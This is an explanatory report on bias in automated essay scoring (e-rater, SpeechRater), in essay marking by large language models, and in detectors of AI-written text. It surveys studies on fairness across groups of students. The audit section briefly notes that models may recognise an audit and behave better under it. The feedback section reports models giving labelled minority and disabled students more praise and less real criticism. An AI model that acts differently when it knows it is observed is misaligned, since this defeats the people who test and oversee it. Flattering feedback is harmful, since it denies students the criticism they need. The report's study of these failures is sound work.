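Baker and Hawn describe an earlier study (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2009) in which e-rater gave Hispanic and Asian-American eleventh graders significantly higher scores than human raters did. E-rater was more accurate for White and African American students. The overscoring did not recur among GRE test takers, although the figure for Asian test takers is close to the limit. The GRE studies covered older students and used a later version of e-rater, so either change could explain the difference.

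In 2012 the same three researchers published a study of about 3,000 GRE issue essays and 3,000 argument essays. On issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated more closely with a human rater's marks than two human raters' marks did with each other, for both sexes and every ethnic group. But a high correlation does not rule out bias, because adding half a point to every essay from one group would leave the correlation within that group unchanged. E-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. On argument essays, e-rater gave African American test takers an average of about 3.1, while human raters gave them about 3.3. A separate ETS evaluation of more than 750,000 essays found that this gap was up to 0.18 standard deviations. Baker and Hawn report that the 2012 study also found lower machine scores for speakers of Arabic and Hindi, and that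 neither it nor the 2009 study found a meaningful difference between men and women.

### Explanations for the gaps

The researchers' leading explanation for the Chinese result was that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise long passages of correct, general-purpose English. Human raters mark down text that does not address the question, but e-rater gave credit for its length and fluency. Two findings support this explanation. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where stock passages are harder to fit in, and it was absent in Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland. The TOEFL evidence fits less well because, according to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater also tended to inflate TOEFL scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

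Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined how human raters and e-rater arrive at their marks to explain the score differences. They found that human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might decide that an essay with no real argument cannot get more than a 3, however well it reads. In a weighted sum, a weakness only subtracts points, and length and an impressive vocabulary can make up for them.

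An earlier version of this work, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, shows that such compensation could have happened in the Chinese essays. These essays had more language errors than average, but they also had more words, more structural parts and more sophisticated vocabulary. Five expert raters then re-marked 90 of the issue essays from China on which e-rater and the human raters had disagreed most. They also re-marked 313 argument essays by test takers from China and Taiwan and by African Americans. The researchers concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and sometimes undervalued content.

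Those conclusions suggest one reason e-rater might underrate African American test takers, since a formula that overvalues length will be unfair to anyone who makes a good argument briefly. Baker and Hawn think dialect probably accounts for some of the racial differences in essay scoring. A feature that counts departures from standard English may treat a dialect form as a mistake, while a human rater may see that the meaning is clear. In 2022, they knew of no published study that had tested this.

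### What a gap can prove

All these comparisons treat the human marks as correct. As with the biased misbehaviour records, if the raters were prejudiced, a machine that had learned their prejudice would show no gap and pass ETS's test, while one that gave every essay the mark it deserved could fail.

The direction of a gap therefore matters. E-rater scored African American argument essays lower than human raters did. If the raters were also prejudiced against these writers, the true gap would be larger than the measured one, so such prejudice cannot explain the gap. The gap for essays from China is more ambiguous, because e-rater may have been too generous, the raters too harsh, or both. The human marks for China had the smallest spread of any group ETS listed, which might mean that raters recognised memorised passages and gave many of the essays the same low mark, or that they failed to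 distinguish good essays from bad ones. The essays' length and error counts make overgenerous machine scores the more likely explanation, but the experts who re-marked the essays were human raters too and could also have been too harsh.

Independent evidence of writing ability could help to settle such questions, but it is weak. ETS once compared human and e-rater scores with coursework from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. One human rater's marks correlated at 0.31 with trained raters' grades for the coursework, against 0.24 for an early version of e-rater. The correlations with grades from the students' own professors were only 0.13 and 0.12. Another approach is to test both human and machine marks for bias by comparing students whose overall English is about equally good. Chang, Cai and Hansen (2023) did this for a test of spoken English and found moderate bias by native language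 among students in grades 9 to 12.

Even if the human marks are sound, a gap between a group's machine and human marks does not show that the machine treats equally good work unequally. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) demonstrates this with 26,710 spoken answers from 4,452 people taking an English test. The speakers were divided equally among six native languages, and human raters had marked their answers from 1 to 4. The researchers simulated an almost perfect machine by fitting a model to the human marks plus random noise, with no information about anyone's native language. It still underscored German speakers by 0.13 standard deviations and overscored Japanese speakers by 0.11. This happened because an imperfect model pulls its predictions towards the middle of the scale, and the German speakers' human marks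 were unusually high while the Japanese speakers' were unusually low. When the researchers compared samples with the same spread of human marks in every group, the gaps almost vanished.

This pull towards the middle cannot explain the GRE results for China. Test takers from Taiwan and Korea had even lower human marks, and e-rater did not overscore them.

Loukina and colleagues distinguished three kinds of fairness. Scores can be equally accurate for every group, match human marks on average for each group, or be the same for people with the same human mark, whatever their group. They built three real scoring models and measured how much of the variation in each model's errors was linked to native language.

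| Model | Correlation with human marks | Linked to language, groups as a whole | Linked to language, people with the same human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each language | 0.72 | Not significant | 13.5% |
| One model, 34 features least linked to language | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Separate models removed the gaps between whole groups but more than doubled the differences between people with the same human mark. Dropping the features most closely linked to native language widened the group gaps and reduced those differences, but it also made the scores somewhat less accurate. All three models were about equally accurate across the groups.

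The choice of definition can reverse the direction of a bias. Baker and Hawn cite a study in which SpeechRater, ETS's software for scoring spoken English, overscored Chinese speakers and underscored German speakers. When Loukina and colleagues compared whole groups, their 77-feature model also overscored Chinese speakers and underscored German speakers, relative to Spanish speakers. Among people with the same human mark, however, the model scored German speakers higher than Spanish speakers and Chinese speakers lower.

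For an international admissions test, equal scores for equal performance should matter most, because universities compare applicants from every country. But a single human mark is an imperfect measure of performance, and two raters' marks in this data correlated at only 0.66. Since German speakers usually did well, a German speaker with a mark of 2 is more likely to have had a harsh rater than a Japanese speaker with the same mark. A machine that scored both perfectly would give the German speaker a higher score on average, and so appear biased. Johnson and McCaffrey propose tests that correct for such random error in human marks. The tests still depend on raters being fair to every group, which Johnson and McCaffrey advise checking first.

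### Safeguards and current tests

ETS originally considered letting e-rater replace one of the two people who marked each GRE essay. On average, this would have worked well. In a study of 5,950 people who took the writing test twice, a score that combined one human rater with e-rater came within half a point of the person's other result 77.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for two human raters. But because of the gaps for test takers from China and for African Americans, ETS chose to use e-rater only as a check.

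Under this system, one person marks the essay and e-rater scores it separately. If the two scores are within half a point of each other, the human mark stands. Otherwise a second person marks the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human marks. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second rater. It also developed software that looks for passages closely resembling another test taker's essay. ETS found no group differences of concern in the resulting scores, and Ramineni and Williamson conclude that the check kept e-rater's gaps from harming anyone's result.

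The check protects test takers from the machine's errors much better than from human prejudice. If e-rater has learned a prejudice from past marks, its score will tend to match that of a human rater with the same prejudice, and no second person will read the essay. A second human rater might also share the prejudice, but could disagree with the first.

Some tests do not involve a person in every score. By 2023, according to Johnson and McCaffrey, software was scoring tens of millions of answers from American schoolchildren, and some states had moved to scoring all students' written answers this way. One standard they quote, from the multistate test PARCC, required software to agree exactly with human marks at least 65% of the time. Such standards measure how well software predicts human marks overall, but not whether it is fair to each group. They say that the standardised mean difference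 is the most common fairness check, and that it was the only one required in a recent competition to score answers from the national assessment of American students.

Some newer scoring models learn from the text of essays instead of using hand-picked features. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained one on students' persuasive essays and compared its scores by gender, race and whether students were still learning English. Its scores agreed closely with human marks. Unlike a general chatbot asked to mark an essay, such a model still learns its standard from human marks, including any bias in them.

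Language tests also use software to mark speech. The software usually has to transcribe the words first, which adds another source of error. According to LaFlair and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Psychometrics for Digital-First Assessments*, the Duolingo English Test trains its scoring software on answers that two experts each graded, with a third settling large disagreements. They warn that most speech recognition systems are not trained on second-language speakers, so a person with a clear but unfamiliar accent may lose marks. They recommend comparing the scores of equally proficient people from different groups. Baker and Hawn cite a study in which SpeechRater was much less accurate for people who appeared to have a speech impairment but had not asked for special arrangements.

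When The Hechinger Report covered e-rater, ETS still described it as working alongside human raters on operational tests, and relied on its score alone only for practice. The University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* (2026) reports that several other organisations that run standardised language tests also use automated scoring. It covers a dissertation that found significant shortcomings in the technology, especially where a result can decide whether someone may study, work or live in another country.

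## Essay marking by large language models

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text that was not gathered to teach marking. To get a mark, a teacher writes an instruction, called a prompt, that usually contains the question, the student's essay and a rubric (the written criteria for each mark). Some prompts also include a few essays that people have already marked. Teachers often don't need to write anything, because companies that sell learning platforms now advertise built-in grading tools, as *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) notes.

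Anyone who had e-rater's formula could see which features earned a score, but a general model has no such formula. The developer's assumptions are instead in the prompt: how the rubric separates a good essay from an excellent one, which marked essays serve as examples, and what the prompt reveals about the student. Where the rubric is vague, the model relies on associations from its training text. If that text links slang with poor work, the model may lower a student's mark for using slang, even though no examiner decided to penalise it.

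### Lenient marks, bunched in the middle

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) brought wide attention to one fault of these models. It was based on *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* by Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), who had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university. Human markers gave the essays an average of 66.1 out of 100, and the table shows how far each version's average was above or below that.

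| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and rubric | +1.2 (not significant) | −3.6 |
| Essay and rubric, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| The same, with human marks as a guide | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| The same, with human marks and feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The headline is right for most of these set-ups but not all. GPT-5.1 Instant gave lower marks than the human markers when it was given only an essay and the rubric, but its marks were 10.9 higher than theirs when all the essays went into one long chat. Most British degree classes are ten marks wide, so a university that tested the first set-up and then used the second could move a typical student up a whole class with the same model, rubric and essays.

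Every set-up also narrowed the range of marks. On average, the models gave about 16 marks more than the human marker to an essay the human had given 50, and about 13 fewer to one the human had given 80. The models' marks rose by only 0.038 for each extra mark from the human, so two essays that the human had marked 30 apart were only about one mark apart. Some of this narrowing may be due to the human marks. Only one academic had marked each essay, and Kay and colleagues deliberately picked essays from across the range, including some whose marks were extreme partly by chance. A perfect second marker would also have moved those marks towards the middle, though hardly by this much.

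Newer models also bunch their marks around the middle. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by Cambridge psychologists, describes a test of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 761 psychology essays, using the best of many prompts for each model. The three models' combined marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The range of grades was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, and the researchers suspect that this explains the difference, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. A model that gives every essay a middling mark will appear more accurate at a university where most essays deserve one.

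Bunching marks towards the middle can make the average marking error differ between groups even if the model treats every writer alike, because a group with many excellent essays loses marks on average and a group with many weak ones gains them.

The models also respond to features that matter less to people. In the OpRaise test, longer essays, more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary all raised the models' marks but made little difference to the human marks. This seems to conflict with *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, in which Mathew, Taher and colleagues found that models from the GPT and Llama families gave short or underdeveloped essays higher marks than human raters did. The two findings are compatible if Mathew's raters marked short essays down more heavily than the psychology markers did. Nobody can therefore tell the direction of the error without knowing how the local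 markers grade.

School answers of a few sentences are no easier for language models to mark. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's answers to the same ten questions. The models' scores matched human scores less closely on reading questions than on science questions. How consistently people scored a question did not predict how well the models scored it, so a school cannot assume that models will do well on the questions its teachers find easy to mark.

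### Changing the student's stated identity

Researchers look for bias between groups by changing the identity attached to an essay, comparing machine and human marks by group on real essays, or rewriting the same answer in different kinds of English.

Changing only the student identity stated in the prompt gives the clearest evidence of cause. If two prompts differ by one word and the marks differ consistently over many essays, that word caused the difference. But this method can only detect how the model responds to the stated identity, not how it treats the way a group's students actually write.

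*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes an early test in which the education researcher Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of student writing with different student profiles. The model gave lower scores when the profile mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school. The order of the prompts within a conversation also affected the scores.

Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's story twice, changing only the word "White" to "Black" in the description of the student. ChatGPT scored the "White" student 1 out of 2 and the "Black" student 0. It also commented on "several" spelling errors for the "White" student and "numerous" ones for the "Black" student.

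One pair of answers is weak evidence of racial bias, because ChatGPT's replies vary from run to run. Suppose it gave this story a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, whatever the student's race. The White student would then get the higher mark in one comparison in four, and the Black student would in another one in four. In another experiment in the same paper, adding one or two blank spaces to a prompt produced a very different document, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. Hardy replies that a teacher may ask for only one response and act on it. That is true, and the child with the 0 is no better off if the cause was chance. But erratic marking and racial bias need different remedies, and one pair of answers is not enough to tell which caused the difference.

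Much larger audits outside education give reason for caution. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only in the applicant's name. They had chosen 36 comparisons in advance. About two of these would look significant by chance alone, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The test could detect bias, since it picked up artificial disparities that the researchers had planted. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

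One weakness of a null result like this is that the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and they may behave better when they do. Results can also depend on the cue used to signal a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group, such as a name or an explicit label, changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Sometimes the direction of the apparent bias also depended on the cue.

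Hardy's example does not establish that language models mark Black children down, and an audit of job applicants' names cannot rule that out. A convincing test for schools would look more like the one in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk et al., 2026), which examined advice to students. It used 15 descriptions of the student, including a neutral "a student", varied how much other information the model was given about the student, and collected 243,000 responses from six models.

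### Bias in written feedback

The evidence that student labels matter is stronger for comments than for marks. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) comment several times on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders. Between runs they changed one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student has a learning disability designation". They then identified the words that appeared unusually often under each description.

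When the prompt described a student by race, by a disability or as an English learner, the feedback tended to include more praise, less substantive criticism and comments that assumed limited ability. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in teachers, especially White teachers, who may hold back criticism of minority students for fear of seeming racist. Without that criticism, students may not know that an argument fails and needs fixing.

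The researchers' prompt encouraged some of these differences. It asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then gave the label, so the models had reason to treat the label as a need. A teacher might want exactly that for a learning disability, but it is harder to defend for race, which doesn't indicate what an essay lacks. When the researchers used names such as Lakisha or Juan instead of labels, the effects were smaller and less consistent, which fits the null result for job applicants' names. The study counted words and did not test whether students revised their essays any worse.

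*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she" in an essay changed the models' feedback by a small to medium amount. The effect of explicitly stating the student's gender varied by model.

### Comparing groups on real essays

ETS compared e-rater's marks with human marks for each group of students. This method reflects how students really write, but it cannot isolate the cause of any difference it finds, and any flaws in the human marks carry over into the results.

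Early results conflicted. A 2023 study of GPT-4 found no significant bias by gender or first language, while ETS researchers found in 2024 that, compared with human raters, GPT-4o marked Asian American students down more than other groups. Yang, Raković and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on about 5,600 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 (*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, 2025). They asked it to mark each essay and, in a separate session, to guess the writer's gender and whether English was the writer's first language.

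First language affected GPT-4o's marks, but gender made almost no difference. Among students whose language background the model had predicted correctly, its marks were an average of 0.21 points further from the human marks for non-native writers than for native writers, on a six-point scale. This gap disappeared among students whose background it had predicted wrongly or not at all.

GPT-4o guessed whether writers were native speakers and marked their essays in separate sessions, so the study cannot show that recognising non-native writers caused it to mark them worse. The essays that are easiest to recognise as non-native may simply be the hardest to mark. GPT-4o's guesses were right about 82% of the time, whereas calling every writer a native speaker would have been right for 90% of these essays.

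Developers often report the share of machine marks that fall within one point of the human mark, but this figure can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model marks 1,000 essays from each of two groups on a scale of 1 to 6, with a pass mark of 4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the human mark | 800 | 600 |
| One point too high | 100 | 0 |
| One point too low | 100 | 400 |
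| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Average error | 0 | −0.4 |

The model scores 100% for both groups, yet on average it lowers marks by 0.4 of a point in Group B and not at all in Group A. If 300 essays in each group deserve a 4, and the errors are spread evenly across the scale, 30 students in Group A and 120 in Group B wrongly fail.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons by first language. It tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on 480 marked essays. The test set was 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. The human marks were available only as three bands, low, medium and high. The model chose the right band for 77.8% of essays and came within one band for 99.98%. The second figure is weak evidence of accurate marking, because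 a model that marked every essay medium would have reached 100%.

Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of East Asian languages (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). It moved up 52% of low-band essays by speakers of European languages by at least one band, against 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. It moved 21% of high-band essays by speakers of European languages down to medium, against 44% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. Bunching scores towards the middle cannot produce this pattern, because it would affect all the essays in a band alike. A shortage of training essays cannot explain it either, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of the 480 training essays, yet the model underscored Korean speakers and overscored Spanish speakers.

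Gayed offers two explanations. The model's marks may depend on features of style that the rubric does not cover. Or the bands may be coarse enough to hide a real difference, with European writers in the medium band writing better than East Asian writers in the same band. If each region's marks follow a bell curve that matches its shares of low, medium and high essays, a marker who made no mistakes would still score the European essays higher within each band. The middle column gives rough estimates of these differences.

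| Band | Gap expected from a perfect marker | Model's gap (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.21 | 0.30 |

On this estimate, real differences in quality account for much of the gap among strong essays but little of it among weak ones. Random error in the human marks would raise all three expected gaps, so the calculation suggests some bias but does not prove it. The direction of the gap also differs from that of e-rater, which had been too generous to test takers from mainland China.

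### The same content in different English

Rewriting one answer in several styles changes the language but keeps the content the same, which neither of the other methods can do. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammatical errors, once in slang and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked each of the four versions out of 10 and were explicitly told not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

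| Average marks lost on essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve comparisons was significant, with Qwen taking off 0.4 of a mark for non-native phrasing in mathematics. The models could check those answers against a correct solution, while essays left more room for marking by impression. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, likewise link how far machine marks can be trusted to how far explicit criteria can determine the mark.

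Jadhav and colleagues report very large effect sizes, up to 4.25 standard deviations for slang. They divided the average loss by the spread of the losses, and Llama deducted roughly the same amount from every essay, so the figure reflects the penalty's consistency more than its size. A bigger doubt is whether the rewritten essays kept the same content, since turning a careful argument into slang can blur it and no human markers scored the rewritten versions to check. The study also used only 20 essays, which came from the researchers rather than from students.

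Dialect raises a more serious question of fairness than slang does, because a dialect has its own rules and is not careless English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) explains that African American English, for instance, has its own grammar and sounds. The best recent evidence comes from an experiment on housing, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten models made more than half a million judgements of the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and linked different dialects with different stereotypes. An essay marker built on such a model might mark essays using the same associations. But judging whether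 somebody is trustworthy is a different task from applying a rubric, so the size of any effect on marks is unknown.

### Remedies

Removing names and labels from the prompt is easy and prevents every effect that depends on them, including most of what Tan and colleagues found. It doesn't prevent the penalties for slang and non-native phrasing, which arose without any label, because a teacher can't remove a student's dialect from the essay.

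Telling the model to ignore style did not prevent those penalties either. Jadhav and colleagues gave this instruction every time, so it is unclear whether it reduced the penalties.

Another approach is to show the model some essays that local staff have marked. In the bioscience study, this cut the excess from about 7 marks to between 2 and 5, but the marks stayed bunched together, and adding the markers' written feedback did not help further. OpRaise advises each university to test a system on its own essays before using it, which is sensible because accuracy varied so much among three universities. The test should compare results between groups as well as check the overall average. If a model is 7 marks too generous to one group and 4 to another, subtracting 6 from everyone's mark removes most of the average error but leaves the 3-mark gap between the groups.

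Fine-tuning improves accuracy more reliably. On the same TOEFL essays, agreement with the human bands was 0.39 for GPT-3 without fine-tuning and 0.70 for the fine-tuned Gemma, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that gain comes from Gemma being a newer model. The gap by first language remained after fine-tuning. Gayed also describes an earlier study that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers and tested it on other essays by the same groups. The model scored all four groups too high, especially German speakers, and met ETS's standards only for Spanish speakers.

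Human review can protect students, depending on where it comes in the marking process. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from January 2026, considers several ways of combining people and AI in high-stakes exams. When the machine only checks human marks, as e-rater did on the GRE, its bias does little harm.

If the machine marks first and people check only the doubtful cases, a consistent bias can go undetected. Gayed's model marked in steps of half a point, and its average gap between European and East Asian writers was smaller than one step. Using a second model to find the doubtful cases would help little, because the models in the OpRaise test agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers, and at least two of the three gave the same degree class for over 99% of essays. To a reviewer reading one essay at a time, a mark half a point out looks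 like ordinary disagreement between examiners, so the bias becomes visible only when somebody sorts the marks by group.

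## Detectors of AI-written work

Schools and universities also use software to judge whether students wrote their own essays. A teacher who suspects plagiarism can look for the source, but a language model composes new sentences, so there is usually no source to find. An AI detector gives the teacher a score, often presented as the probability that a machine wrote the text. As *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, detectors cannot provide evidence for their scores, which leaves an honest student with little to rebut.

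### Why plain writing looks machine-made

Early detectors assumed that if a language model could easily predict a text, a language model had probably written it. This is a reasonable starting point, because a model writes by picking likely words one after another. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. The detector runs the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on all the words before it. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

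perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Some researchers report the logarithm of perplexity, called entropy.

Suppose a student has written "I think that" and continues with "it is very important". If the model gave these four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.8. If the last word were "momentous" instead, with a probability of 1/400, the perplexity would be the fourth root of 6,400, or 8.9, about triple. Someone who has studied English for only a few years may not know "momentous" and will write "important" every time. Their essay then has the low perplexity that the detector treats as a sign of machine writing.

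Learners also make mistakes, which raise perplexity because a model rarely predicts a misspelt word. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found that in Czech, which has more complicated word forms than English, learners' mistakes raise perplexity more than their small vocabulary lowers it. Essays by non-native writers of Czech had higher perplexity on average than essays by native schoolchildren, and three kinds of detector showed no systematic bias against the non-native writers. In the English essays they examined, the small vocabulary had the larger effect.

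### The 2023 test of seven detectors

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

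The researchers then asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Detectors that flagged the simplified essays were partly right, because ChatGPT had rewritten them. The fall is stronger evidence of a flaw, because the TOEFL essays passed as human more often after ChatGPT had edited them. Cheats can exploit the same weakness. When the researchers told ChatGPT to rewrite its own college application essays in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

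However, the comparison between the two groups was weak. The American writers were about thirteen or fourteen, while people usually take the TOEFL to apply to university, and the two groups were answering different questions. The TOEFL essays also came from a forum, and people who post essays there are not a random sample of second-language writers. The small number of essays matters less, because chance could move an average based on 91 essays by about ten percentage points, and the gap was 56 points.

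Liang and colleagues partly answered the objection about age and task by analysing 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than other abstracts, even among papers with similar review scores, although the statistical evidence was modest.

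Perplexity alone probably doesn't account for the whole gap. When Al Ali and colleagues measured the same student essays with a newer language model, the average entropy was 2.5 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones (perplexities of about 12 and 20). If each group's scores are normally distributed with the reported spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the American essays would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays. That is a serious bias, but less than half of what Liang and colleagues observed.

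The 61.3% figure is for seven detectors from early 2023, some of which no longer exist. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, according to *AI for scientific integrity*. The education company Quill withdrew another of the seven that summer, according to The Hechinger Report.

### Training on second-language writers

Researchers at ETS replied with far more data in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2024). According to *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025), they trained detectors on 10,000 essays by GRE test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, covering 50 questions. The best detector was almost 100% accurate on essays held back from training and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

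This detector still used perplexity, but combined it with e-rater's measurements of grammar, vocabulary and organisation. Because the human essays came from actual GRE test takers, the detector could learn that low perplexity alone does not identify a machine. For instance, simple words alongside several grammatical mistakes suggest a learner, since ChatGPT makes few mistakes.

The result suggests that the bias of earlier detectors was at least partly representation bias, which better data can reduce. Collecting more essays works here because the labels are reliable, unlike marks given by human graders. The label "human" is almost certainly correct for an essay typed in a supervised test centre or written before ChatGPT existed.

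The ETS researchers' GRE work does not refute Liang and colleagues, because it tested detectors the researchers had built themselves, while Liang's team tested products that anyone could use. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) cites the GRE work to argue against banning detectors, but also explains why detection is easier in standardised tests. The questions are fixed, the tests are timed and supervised, and thousands of genuine answers are available for training detectors. A university that sets new coursework every term has few of these advantages.

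A detector can fail badly on writing unlike its training data. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple detector on Czech newspapers, magazines and books, and machine-written imitations of them. It wrongly flagged 9% of essays by non-native writers and 6% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was available.

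Training data also become outdated as new language models appear. Hao found that detectors trained on essays from several GPT-4-era models did poorly on essays by GPT-5, and that training on essays from every model solved the problem. In the experiment by Zu and colleagues, detectors trained on only one version of GPT missed between 84 and 522 of 1,000 essays by another version, but wrongly flagged at most 32 of 1,000 human essays. Detectors trained on outdated data therefore seem to miss more cheating without accusing more honest students. Zu and colleagues did not check whether this holds for every group of students.

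### Current detectors and their errors by group

A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports that across six experiments, detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of writing by non-native students and 3.2% of writing by native speakers. These medians are close to Liang's averages, but results varied enormously between detectors.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, measured those differences using manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to a professional editing company. They ran 13 detectors on each manuscript before and after a native speaker edited it. The table shows, for some of the detectors, the percentage of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that each wrongly flagged.

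| Detector | Original manuscript | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Log-rank, which flagged everything, scores only how predictable the words are, while Binoculars, which flagged almost nothing, compares the predictions of different language models. The author and content stayed the same, so the changes in errors after editing come from the language alone. Editing more than halved MAGE's errors but increased LastDE+'s by more than a third, so a student cannot know which style is safe. The data include no native speakers, so they cannot be used to test whether native speakers would have fared better.

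Some of the worst false-positive rates reflect a badly chosen threshold. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces results for GLTR, another detector based on predictability. It wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. But a stricter threshold lets more machine-written text through.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of student groups. It tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, of whom 10,664 were still learning English. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag English learners, though usually by a small margin. Seven flagged at least some groups of non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, but only one did so for White English learners. There were far fewer White learners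 (about 1,200, against 9,400 non-White learners), so the study may have missed some real differences for them.

One version of a detector called DeTeCtive made 15 to 16 percentage points more errors on essays by non-White English learners than on other students' essays. That version was also no better than chance at telling human from machine writing. Glimpse, with an AUC of 0.95, had gaps of up to 7 points for these learners. Desklib was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.99, and showed no significant gap for any combination of gender, race, income and English-learner status. Across the 16 detectors, greater accuracy tended to go with less bias. (Among tools tested on scholarly abstracts, the most accurate was the most biased against non-native authors, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds*.)

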